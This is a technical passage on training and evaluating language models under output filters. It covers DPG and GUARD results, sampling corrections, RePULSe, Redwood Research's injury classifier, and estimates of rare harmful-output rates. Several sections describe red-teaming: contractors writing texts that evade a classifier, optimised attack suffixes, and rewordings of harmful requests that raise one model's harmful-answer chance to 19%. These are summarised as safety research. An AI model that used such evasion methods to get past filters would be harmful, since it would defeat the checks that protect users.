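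Reusing outputs from rejection-sampling fine-tuning would distort the result, because the model may have memorised them and would then give them inflated probabilities. Scoring tokens other than the ones the base model drew would also distort it, because Gemma-2B can write "amazing" as a single token or as "ama" followed by "zing", and these count as different outputs with different probabilities.

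### The two GUARD experiments

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on the two tasks used as examples throughout: generating 30-token texts that contain "amazing" with Gemma-2B, and generating stories that open gloomily and end happily with GPT-2. The stories began with the five openings in a test set that had the lowest positivity scores, so the story results cover only those five openings.

They compared warm-start DPG with ordinary DPG, with supervised training on accepted base-model outputs (rejection-sampling fine-tuning), and with prompting. The prompted model is just the base model with an instruction in front, and some of the prompts added example sentences. All the trained models had the same sampling budget within each task. The results for "amazing", after filtering, were as follows:

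| Method | Acceptance rate | KL(g‖g′) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0023 | 0 |
| Prompting | High, with no training | Large |
| Supervised training | Well above the base rate | Below 3 nats |
| DPG | Well above the base rate | Below 3 nats, and lower than with supervised training |
| Warm-start DPG | 0.416 | 0.633 nats |

The entries without exact figures come from results the paper gives as plots. For every model produced by supervised training, warm-start DPG produced one with both a higher acceptance rate and a lower divergence. The methods ranked in the same order on the stories, where warm-start DPG raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306. Prompting helped less there, which Kim and colleagues attribute to GPT-2's smaller size.

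The two numbers in the last row of the table may not describe the same model. The 0.416 comes from the paper's main results, and the 0.633 from an appendix that compares warm-start DPG with the forced-token sampler. Both passages refer to the same plot, but neither states that the numbers come from the same run, and the researchers tried three batch sizes. If both numbers describe one model, its forward KL is 0.633 + 0.877 = 1.51 nats, compared with 6.07 for the base model. The pairing is plausible, but anyone quoting it as a measured trade-off between speed and distortion should confirm it first, for instance by rerunning the published code.

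Kim and colleagues describe the remaining distortion as minimal. That is fair compared with the forced-token sampler, but 0.633 nats isn't negligible. The drifted model was only 0.59 nats from g after filtering, yet it had almost lost an output that makes up a quarter of the target. An average of 0.633 nats could reflect a similar loss, or it could come from mild differences spread over all texts, with a typical text from g about 1.9 times as probable under g as under g′.

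Step 2 of the estimate produces a log ratio for every accepted base-model output. A histogram of these ratios would show whether a small group of texts accounts for most of the divergence. Reading the texts with the largest ratios would show what the model has stopped writing.

### Diversity and keyword position

Kim and colleagues used two other measures to look for lost variety. For Self-BLEU, they scored how much each of 100 outputs overlapped with the other 99, in pairs of words (2-grams) or longer sequences, and averaged the scores. They also converted 500 outputs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs. Higher values on either measure mean the outputs are more alike.

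| Task | Outputs from | Self-BLEU, 2-grams | Self-BLEU, 5-grams | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | g | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| | DPG, filtered | 0.342 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| | Prompting, filtered | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| Happy endings | g | 0.744 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| | DPG, filtered | 0.753 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| | Prompting, filtered | 0.827 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

DPG's outputs were nearly as varied as those of g, while the prompted outputs were clearly more repetitive. The table leaves out supervised training, so it doesn't show whether DPG produced more diverse outputs than supervised training as well as a better KL divergence.

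Prompting changes where the keyword appears in the text. The DPG model spread "amazing" about as evenly as g did, while the prompted model tended to put it near the start, as it also did with "restaurant" and "world". One prompted text opens with "3 most amazing facts about marine animals" and then trails off into fragments such as "paragraph, paragraph". Similarly, among the stories with happy endings, those from g and the DPG model became cheerful gradually, while the prompted ones turned cheerful soon after the gloomy opening.

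Gemma-2B and GPT-2 are small and follow instructions poorly by current standards. A stronger model would follow the instruction more often, which would reduce −log AR. But there is no reason to expect it to reduce KL(g‖g′), because telling a model to include a word is different from telling it to write as it otherwise would and happen to include that word.

These diversity measures are useful, but they miss many differences from g because Self-BLEU and semantic similarity compare a model's outputs only with each other. Suppose a trained model always passes but returns C a quarter of the time and D three-quarters of the time, the reverse of g. Two random outputs differ exactly as often as under g, so the measured variety is the same, but KL(g‖g′) is 0.55 nats. Similarly, a model that replaced every text about travel with an equally varied set about cooking could score as well as g.

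The goal is to match g's similarity score, not to get the lowest score possible, although the paper's tables mark lower as better. A model that writes varied nonsense also gets low scores. The DPG stories scored 0.868 against 0.876 for g, so they were if anything slightly too varied on this measure.

Average pairwise similarity also barely changes when a model loses a rare kind of output. If 1% of the texts in g are poems, a model that never writes poems will have almost the same average similarity, and a sample of 100 texts from g has a 37% chance of containing no poems. The scores have no confidence intervals, so we can't tell whether the gap between 0.365 and 0.372 is larger than sampling noise. Scores from the two tasks aren't comparable because the embeddings came from different models.

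Measuring keyword position involves a comparison with g, but only along one dimension. Grouping texts by keyword position can hide differences between two distributions but can't create them, so the KL divergence between the distributions of keyword position is at most the KL divergence between the full distributions of texts. A large divergence in keyword position therefore shows that something has changed, but a small one doesn't rule out changes in other features of the texts.

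### Sampling methods that correct the trained model

Filtering keeps every output that passes and discards the rest. A more elaborate sampler can also reject some passing outputs that a′ produces too often, which moves the result from g′ back toward g. Kim and colleagues considered two such methods before choosing simple rejection.

Quasi-rejection sampling (QRS), which *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) introduced, accepts an output with probability

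min(1, w(y)/β), where w(y) = g(y)/a′(y).

Here w(y) is the DPG weight, and β is an adjustable number unrelated to the KL penalty. When β is close to zero, every passing output gets in, which is simple filtering. When β is at least as large as the largest weight, the accepted outputs follow g exactly. Classical rejection sampling requires a known upper limit on the weights, while QRS works without one and accepts some error. This is what it does to the drifted model, whose weights are 0.77 for C and 25 for D:

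| β | Draws per accepted output | D's share | KL from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.01 | 1% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6% | 0.18 |
| 25 | 25 | 25% | 0 |

With full correction, sampling exactly from g takes 25 draws from the trained model per accepted output, compared with five from the untrained base model. Training raised the acceptance rate from 20% to 99%, but it made the model a worse starting point for anyone who needs exact samples from g.

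Independent Metropolis–Hastings (IMH) is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, so it produces each output by modifying or replacing the previous one. It starts from a passing output y and draws another passing output y* from the trained model. It then switches to y* with probability min(1, w(y*)/w(y)), and otherwise keeps y. After enough steps, the current output follows g. In the drifted model, a proposed switch from C to D is always accepted, but the trained model rarely proposes D. A proposed switch from D to C is accepted only 3% of the time. D's share rises from 1% to 13% after 17 steps, which take about 18 draws. QRS reaches the same share with 13 draws.

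Kim and colleagues compared the methods on the "amazing" task, using a deliberately poor trained model with a KL(g‖g′) of about 2 nats:

| Reduction in divergence | Cost with QRS | Cost with IMH |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 1.36 times simple filtering | 10 times |
| By 90% | Almost 10 times | 50 times |

This comparison uses a lower bound on KL(g‖g′). The researchers sorted 1,000 texts from each distribution into ten groups by the position of "amazing" and compared the groups. They couldn't use the estimate described above because it requires the probability of each text, which no one can compute for IMH after a given number of steps, even though one can draw samples from it. When the bound fell by half, the true divergence may have fallen by less.

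Their main objection to IMH is that every step needs a new passing output, so each step takes at least as much computation as a complete run of simple filtering. They conclude that effort is better put into bringing a′ closer to g. The four-output example supports this conclusion, since the balanced model needs no correction. The 2021 paper on QRS also found that MCMC methods based on small local changes did much worse than methods that draw whole texts from a good model with a similar amount of computation. QRS has the further advantages that its outputs are independent and its distance from g can be estimated.

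The objection is weaker when every proposal passes automatically. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* generates proposals with a grammar mask, so the sampler wastes no draws on failures, and Metropolis–Hastings gradually corrects the distortion that masking introduces. The mask requires a filter that can check unfinished text. With such a filter, Parys and colleagues' method could also speed up sampling from a trained model, but it would sample exactly from g′, so the distance to g would not change.

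A correction is pointless if it needs more draws per sample than going back to the base model, which for "amazing" needs 435 draws for each exact sample from g.

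## Training when almost every output already passes

Some filters reject only rare failures, such as abusive replies or garbled text. If the base acceptance rate is 0.999, the filtered distribution is only −log 0.999 ≈ 0.001 nats from the base model. Cutting failures tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, raises the acceptance rate by 0.09 percentage points, but a service that sends a million replies a day would send 100 bad ones instead of 1,000. The failure rate, 1 − AR, is therefore the useful number to report.

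Forward KL is a poor guide here too. A model that never failed but had drifted 0.01 nats from g would be ten times as far from g as the base model. Kim and colleagues' best "amazing" model was 0.63 nats from its target after filtering, so by this measure almost any training would look harmful.

Saving draws isn't a reason to train either, because rejection sampling from the base model takes only 1.001 draws per accepted output. By the earlier formula, training that used 800,000 draws and cut failures tenfold would break even after about 890 million accepted outputs. Training makes sense mainly when the filter can't run once the model is in use. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human reviewers, who could check tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions afterward.

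### Why the training signal is weak

At the start of DPG, every accepted output has weight 1/Z = 1.001 and every failing output has weight 0. A batch of 1,000 draws contains about 999 accepted outputs. Each contributes an update that would make that output more likely, but these updates nearly cancel. Subtracting a baseline of 1 changes the weights to 0.001 for accepted outputs and −1 for failing ones.

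Let A be the average of ∇log a(y) over accepted outputs and R the average over rejected ones. The average over all draws is zero, so ZA = −(1 − Z)R. The contributions to the average update are then

accepted: Z(1/Z − 1)A = −[(1 − Z)²/Z]R,

rejected: −(1 − Z)R.

Rejected outputs therefore supply a fraction Z of the update, which is 99.9% here. For the "amazing" filter, the same calculation gives 0.23%.

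The baseline matters far more here than it did when passes were rare. If all gradients are about the same size and all failures push the model in the same direction, the average update becomes as large as its sampling noise after about a million draws without a baseline, and after about a thousand with one. A thousand draws contain one failure on average.

The training signal also weakens as failures become rarer. A batch of 512 outputs contains no failures 60% of the time when the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and 95% of the time when it is 1 in 10,000. In GRPO without a KL penalty, a group in which every output passes contributes no gradient. With four outputs per prompt and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 99.6% of groups have no failures.

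Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does worse because it discards the failures. If 999 of 1,000 outputs pass, filtering removes one text, the only example of what to avoid. Training on all 1,000 would, on average, leave the model unchanged, so any improvement must come from leaving out that one text.

The loss on held-out accepted outputs can fall by at most 0.001 nats per text, and overfitting easily outweighs that gain. A standard large-sample approximation is that a model with d parameters fitted to n examples ends up about d/(2n) nats from the distribution they came from. With a million texts, 2,000 parameters are enough to cancel the gain, and language models have millions or billions.

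### RePULSe: sampling failures on purpose

One remedy is to look for prompts that provoke failures and train on those. Another is to keep the same prompts and look for bad outputs. Some reinforcement learning methods maximise the average reward of the worst few percent of outputs, but they usually sample these outputs from the model itself, so they also have few failures to train on.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to write bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, relies on a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that gives each output y a score r(y). The second model, called the proposal, learns to sample from

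σ(y) ∝ a′(y) exp(−κ r(y)),

where a larger κ favours low scores more strongly. Because σ includes a′, it favours bad outputs that the current model is still fairly likely to produce. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw several outputs for each prompt from the proposal q, and score them.
2. Update q toward σ by minimising the forward KL, so that q covers many kinds of failure.
3. Weight the outputs from step 1 by a′(y) exp(−κ r(y))/q(y), and rescale the weights for each prompt to sum to 1. Compute the update to a′ that lowers the weighted average of their log probabilities.
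4. Draw new outputs from a′ and compute an ordinary REINFORCE update, which maintains the average reward.
5. Multiply the update from step 3 by a chosen constant, add it to the update from step 4, and apply the sum to a′.

A simpler target keeps only the failing outputs, σ(y) ∝ a′(y)(1 − b(y)). In that case

Σ σ(y) ∇log a′(y) = ∇log(1 − AR),

so step 3 lowers the logarithm of the failure rate. A cut from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 counts as much as one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Plain reward maximisation moves the model in the same direction on any one prompt, but its update is smaller by the factor 1 − AR, so it almost stops once failures are rare.

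Neither update preserves the relative probabilities of passing outputs. Suppose C and D pass, with probabilities in the usual three-to-one ratio, and a third output has probability 0.001 and fails. In an exact calculation with one logit per output, D's share of the passing probability falls from 25% to 12.5% by the time the failure rate reaches 1 in 10,000. The forward KL rises from 0.001 to 0.058 nats. Reward maximisation takes the same path but requires several thousand times as much training. A penalty for moving away from the base model is therefore still needed, and Zhao and colleagues include one in their main experiments.

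In limited tests, the simpler target worked less well. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the proposal learns nothing from a batch in which no output scores below the threshold. In the larger experiments, training the proposal with plain DPG did worse than training it with the loss they chose. If all the outputs sampled for a prompt are identical, DPG still makes that output more likely, and the proposal can get stuck on it. The loss they chose subtracts a second term that averages to zero and cancels the update when the outputs are identical, much as a baseline would.

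### What the RePULSe experiments found

The clearest test used DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, with the single prompt "This man is a" and outputs of at most two tokens. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the exact probability that one would contain a word from a list of mostly swear words. REINFORCE and PPO reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

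In the two larger experiments, they trained on 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad answers. An output counted as a failure if its reward fell below a threshold they chose by reading examples.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
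| Failure threshold | −5 | −7 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Test outputs per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

They compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with extra punishment for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that used a′ as its own proposal. Every method got the same number of samples, but RePULSe spent half of them on the proposal, so it made half as many updates to the main model. They plotted the failure rate against the average reward minus the KL penalty. RePULSe gave a better trade-off at the lower failure rates in the first experiment, and it also improved the trade-off in the second.

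RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically optimised prompt suffixes. That test used only ten prompts, so one more successful attack changes a run's result by ten percentage points.

The advantage depends on training close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, RePULSe fell far behind baselines that had made twice as many passes over the prompts. Zhao and colleagues expect a better base model to be harder to improve, because the proposal would produce few failures to learn from. The method also produces a model trained to write harmful text, and someone could steal or misuse that model.

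### Redwood Research's filter for injuries

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research instead left the generator unchanged and trained a classifier to filter its outputs (Ziegler et al.), so the system used rejection sampling throughout. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, added one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and the goal was for that sentence never to introduce an injury.

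The researchers rejected any continuation that the classifier scored above about 0.002 for injury, a very strict threshold. To measure the effect on quality, they asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations of the same excerpts, where preferring the filtered one 50% of the time would mean equal quality. People also labeled 100,033 new continuations and found injuries in 2,447.

The researchers then tried to make the classifier harder to fool by training it on failures. Contractors wrote injurious texts that it accepted, GPT-3 paraphrased some of them, and contractors wrote more with a tool that suggested word substitutions.

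| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.0017 | 0.0018 |
| Preference for filtered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Injurious continuations missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Minutes to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a new failure, without it | 20 | 44 |

Even before adversarial training, the filter reduced injuries from 2.4% of continuations to about 1 in 36,000 accepted ones. Because the filter missed only two injuries, the 95% interval runs from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate. The time contractors needed to find a failure was more informative, though it measures resistance to attack, not the failure rate in ordinary use.

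The strict threshold changed the target considerably. A perfect filter would accept 97.6% of these continuations, so its target g would be 0.02 nats from the base model. The actual filter accepted about 73%, so its target is 0.32 nats away. Readers hardly noticed a loss of quality, but they were asked only which text was better, and a filter could remove many harmless scenes of danger or conflict without changing their answers.

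### Bounding the rate when no failures appear

If n independent draws contain no failure, the true rate p could still be above zero. The chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 0.05 gives the largest rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −log 0.05 = 2.996. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 clean draws. The exact interval given earlier for zero passes in 1,000 draws ended at 0.0037 instead of 0.003, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error on each side.

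Any failure loosens the bound:

| Failures in n draws | 95% upper bound | Draws needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,100 |

The test passes reliably only if the true failure rate is well below the bound. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, a sample of 30,000 draws contains no failures only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it contains none 74% of the time. As with any acceptance rate, a developer should fix n in advance and should not keep rerunning the test until it passes.

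The bound covers only failures that the filter catches. If the filter wrongly rejects 1 good output in 1,000, the measured failure rate will be at least about 1 in 1,000 however good the model is, and people will have to check the rejected outputs by hand.

### Importance sampling for rarer failures

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million would take three million draws with no failures. Importance sampling can reduce this number, as it did for estimates of Z, by drawing from a model q that fails more often.

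Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build q by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, equal to the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They can also mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or generate only the opening tokens with the altered model and the rest with the original. If only the opening tokens come from the altered model, the weight a(y)/q(y) depends only on those tokens, which limits the growth in variance that long texts usually cause.

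One study tested five models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Importance sampling matched the rates from those 10,000 samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

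The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because the researchers left out requests with no failures in 10,000 draws. Even 10,000 draws without a failure show only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, and one of the estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹². When there are ten failures in 10,000 draws, the interval for the rate still runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. Very low estimates are especially suspect because a proposal that misses a common kind of failure usually gives an estimate that is too low.

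A developer who trains with RePULSe should not rely on its proposal to measure the result, because failures that the proposal never produced would be missing from both the training and the estimate.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples rare outputs differently, using a Markov chain that repeatedly regenerates part of a completion and accepts or rejects the change. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments concern the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they provide little evidence about harmful outputs.

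### Tests against known probabilities

Researchers can check estimates of very small probabilities on models small enough to run billions of times. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used models with one, two and four layers to test methods for estimating how often a random input would produce a given token. The models always output their most likely token, so only the input was random. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

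Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the token, while a second method extrapolated from recorded activations. The second method split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, which turned n activations into n² artificial ones. This works well only if the parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be. In this test, importance sampling was more accurate than the second method, and both were more accurate than plain sampling.

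However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. They did this partly because their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that allows zeros and needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and the extrapolation method's estimates were too high.

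Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that splits a rare event into stages, so that a one-in-a-million event becomes six stages with probability 0.1 each. The program keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies and perturbs them, and repeats. Its estimates were less biased than the extrapolation method's but more scattered. When the error measure treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When the measure penalized underestimates heavily, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. That bias may be acceptable in a safety check, but results from models this small are weak evidence of how accurate either method would be on a large one.

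### How the prompts change the rate

A failure rate is an average over prompts, and a few prompts can account for most of it. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers quickly. A test should therefore sample many prompts once each rather than a few prompts many times.

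Even a large test may not include the worst prompts that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a smaller set of prompts to predict how likely the model is to fail on the worst ones. They estimate the failure probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest score among n prompts.

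When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances were within a factor of ten. Across all set sizes for these requests, the forecasting method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is much easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer.

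Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when the distribution changes. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst cases among unseen prompts, but they split the rewordings at random, so most requests appeared in both halves. If 1 prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability of 0.19 and the rest never fail, the overall failure rate is 1 in 5,300. If that kind of prompt becomes ten times as common, the rate rises to 1 in 530, even though the model has not changed.

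## Comparing methods and reporting the results

Prompts, sampling settings and training budgets can decide which of two training methods comes out ahead, so a fair comparison holds them fixed.

### Giving every method the same task

The base model determines both the starting rate and the target g. Kim and colleagues took the "amazing" task from Khalifa and colleagues but replaced GPT-2 with Gemma-2B. The base rate is 0.0023 for Gemma-2B, compared with the 0.0001 that Korbak and colleagues give for GPT-2 in their 2022 paper on baselines. A method that raised GPT-2's rate to 0.1 would have a 1,000-fold gain, while one that raised Gemma-2B's rate to 0.5 would have a 217-fold gain. Because the starting rates differ, these figures don't show which method is better. Forward KLs from the two models aren't comparable either, because each measures the distance to a different g.

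A change in the filter's threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose 80% of one model's stories end with a joy score above 0.90 and 20% with a score above 0.98, while the shares for a second model are 50% and 40%. The first model ranks higher at a threshold of 0.90 but lower at 0.98. A report should therefore identify the filter exactly. For the happy endings, the main text of Kim and colleagues' paper cites an emotion classifier by Jochen Hartmann, but the appendix links to a different one. The two could give different acceptance rates at the same 0.98 threshold.

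The mix of prompts can also change which model has the higher pass rate. Suppose one model passes 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones, and another passes 70% and 40%. If four-fifths of the prompts are easy, the first model leads by 74% to 64%. If only one-fifth are easy, the second leads by 46% to 26%.

Sampling settings can also change which model has the higher acceptance rate. In a hypothetical example, two models each output a single token. The first assigns probability 0.40 to one failing output and 0.15 to each of four passing ones. The second assigns 0.55 to one passing output and 0.15 to each of three failing ones. At temperature 1, the first model has the higher acceptance rate, 60% against 55%. At temperature 0.5, the rates are 36% and 82%, and at temperature 0 they are 0% and 100%.

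### Budget, tuning effort and checkpoints

An equal budget can mean equal draws, equal updates or equal computing time, and these can favour different methods. In Korbak and colleagues' batch-size test, DPG with a baseline reached an acceptance rate of 0.5 with a quarter as many draws in batches of 256 as in batches of 2,048. But it needed about 3,900 updates with the smaller batches and about 1,950 with the larger ones, so a plot against updates would make the larger batches look twice as fast. Draws are usually the better unit when sampling and filtering take most of the time, but a report should give both counts.

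Kruszewski and colleagues gave most methods in their Lean experiment the same 102,400 proof attempts. Ordinary GRPO and α-DPG spread these over 25,600 visits to problems. Two other methods made 32 attempts per visit, so they had only 3,200 visits, enough to cover at most a third of the training problems. One of the two, which trains directly for pass@k, also used half the learning rate of the others. Its pass@1 rose only from 55.3% to 55.9%, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the objective or the settings kept the gain small. The settings for α-DPG also include a 16-bit number format that the descriptions of the other methods don't mention.

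Tuning one method more than another can distort their ranking, because the best of many noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Suppose repeated runs have a standard deviation of two percentage points. If a researcher tries 13 equally good settings and reports the best result, it will average 3.3 points above their true level. With two settings, the excess is 1.1 points. Each method should get the same number of trials, and the researcher should choose each method's best setting using prompts that are not in the final test.

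Using identical settings for every method can leave some better tuned than others. In the "amazing" experiment, Kim and colleagues tried three batch sizes each for DPG and supervised training, which is fair. But they list a single learning rate for both, which may suit one method better than the other.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in training) can also determine the result of a comparison. In Khalifa and colleagues' supervised run, the pass rate kept rising after the model had begun to move away from g, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass rate would give a later one than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest forward KL. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last one also unfairly favors the first method.

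Once a researcher has chosen a checkpoint, the final measurement needs fresh samples. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true acceptance rate of 0.40, and each gets 1,000 test draws. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.43, but new draws from the chosen checkpoint would average 0.40 because its high estimate was due to chance. If the claim concerns prompts in general, the final test also needs new prompts. Similarly, the final estimate of KL(g‖g′) needs accepted base-model outputs that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. With 2,300 accepted outputs, a researcher could choose the checkpoint on one half and report the estimate from the other, which makes the standard error about 40% larger than using all of them.

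### Ways to state a gain

Kim and colleagues' two tasks show how much the choice of statistic matters:

| Statistic | "Amazing" | Happy endings |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate before and after | 0.0023, 0.416 | 0.005, 0.306 |
| Difference | 41 points | 30 points |
| Ratio | 181 | 61 |
| Largest possible ratio | 435 | 200 |
| Fall in −log AR | 5.20 nats | 4.11 nats |
| Share of the −log AR gap closed | 86% | 78% |
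| Draws saved per accepted output | 432 | 197 |
| Draws still needed per accepted output | 2.4 | 3.3 |

An acceptance rate can't exceed 1, so no method could have improved the happy endings more than 200-fold, while the limit for "amazing" was 435-fold. The improvement ratio for "amazing" was three times as large as the ratio for happy endings, but the different limits make the two hard to compare. Dividing each ratio by its limit just gives the trained acceptance rate again, which for "amazing" is 181/435, or 0.416.

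The share of the gap closed is

[log AR(a′) − log Z]/(−log Z).

On this scale, an untrained model scores 0 and a model that always passes scores 1, whatever the base rate. The two tasks look similar when measured this way. Each doubling of the acceptance rate counts as equal progress. For "amazing", a model scores 0.5 when it passes 4.8% of the time, since 0.048 is the square root of the base rate, 0.0023.

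These statistics can rank two results in opposite orders. Raising a rate from 0.50 to 0.90 gains 40 points and closes 85% of the gap, but the ratio is only 1.8 and each accepted output requires only 0.9 fewer draws. Raising a rate from 0.01 to 0.20 gains 19 points and closes 65% of the gap, but the ratio is 20 and each accepted output requires 95 fewer draws.

For a developer who will use the outputs without a filter, the difference between the acceptance rates matters most, because it gives the extra passing outputs per hundred. If nearly everything already passes, the ratio of the failure rates is easier to read. For a developer who will filter the outputs, draws per accepted output is the more useful measure, because it converts directly into computing costs. The ratio of the acceptance rates gives the proportional increase in accepted outputs from a fixed number of draws. The fall in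 −log AR is the best measure of how far the model has moved toward g, since it uses the same units as the divergence that remains after filtering. A report should always give both acceptance rates, because readers can calculate all of these measures from them.

The 78% for happy endings is calculated from the overall rates for five story openings. If some openings are much harder than others, the average fall in −log AR(x) could be quite different.

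### Plotting acceptance against divergence

No statistic built from acceptance rates alone can rank methods, because a model that always writes the same passing sentence would score best on all of them. Kim and colleagues instead plot each trained model with −log AR on one axis and KL(g‖g′) on the other. A perfect sampler would be at the origin. The base model for "amazing" has a −log AR of 6.07 and a KL(g‖g′) of zero, because filtering its outputs gives g exactly. Diagonal lines join models with equal forward KL, which is the sum of the two coordinates.

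One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. In the four-output example, the base model is at (1.61, 0), the balanced model at (0.22, 0) and the drifted model at (0.01, 0.59). The balanced model dominates the base model. Neither trained model dominates the other, so both are on the frontier.

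Estimating KL(g‖g′) takes many base-model draws when few outputs pass the filter. During training, Korbak and colleagues track a quantity that takes less computation to estimate. When the draws come from a′, this quantity is the average of |w(y) − 1|, where w is the DPG weight, and it equals twice the total variation distance between a′ and g. In the four-output example, the total variation distance is 0.80 for the base model, 0.20 for the balanced model and 0.24 for the drifted one. The estimate can miss outputs that the model now rarely produces. If 100 draws from the drifted model happen to include no D, the estimated distance is 0.12, half the true value.

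### Reading a frontier of pass@1 and coverage

When the filter checks answers to problems, coverage can replace divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues plot pass@1 against pass@256 and draw the frontier as the upper-right edge of the convex hull, the tightest outline that encloses all the points without bending inward.

If a program picks one of two models at random for each problem, its expected scores lie on the line between theirs, so it can reach any point on the straight edges of that outline. For example, splitting the problems evenly between the models trained with α = 0.25 and α = 0.997 would give a pass@1 of 67.2% and a pass@256 of 86.0%. The model trained with α = 0.9 scored 67.0% and 86.0%, so it is no better on either measure. Picking a model at random for every attempt instead would give the same pass@1 and at least as much coverage. This argument relies on both scores being averages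 over problems, and it doesn't apply to a plot of −log AR against KL(g‖g′).

Four of the 21 models in the Lean comparison are undominated, and all four were trained by α-DPG, with α = 0.25, 0.75, 0.96 and 0.997. But 13 of the 21 models were trained by α-DPG, so if the method labels were shuffled at random, all four undominated models would be labelled α-DPG 12% of the time. The result also depends heavily on the run at α = 0.96. Without it, ReMax and the version of GRPO that favours unlikely proofs would both also be undominated. That run may have been lucky, since the runs at α = 0.95 and 0.97 both solved fewer problems.

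The frontier also depends on the number of attempts. The variant of GRPO that favours unlikely proofs has a higher pass@1 than α-DPG with α = 0.25, but α-DPG has the higher pass rate from four attempts onward. A user limited to two attempts should prefer the GRPO variant, so a report should show pass@k for every k up to the largest tested.

Measures of variety can't replace coverage here. The model trained directly for pass@k used the most varied lemmas of the 21 models, with an entropy of 4.27 nats, but it solved two fewer problems than α-DPG with α = 0.25.

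### Uncertainty in a difference

Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. When two models are tested on the same prompts, taking the difference on each prompt before averaging uses this correlation to reduce the standard error. Suppose there are 200 prompts, each model's acceptance rate has a standard deviation of 0.35 across prompts, and the correlation between the two models is 0.9. Treating the two averages as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for their difference. The paired calculation gives 1.1 points, so only the paired analysis could distinguish a gain of three points from noise.

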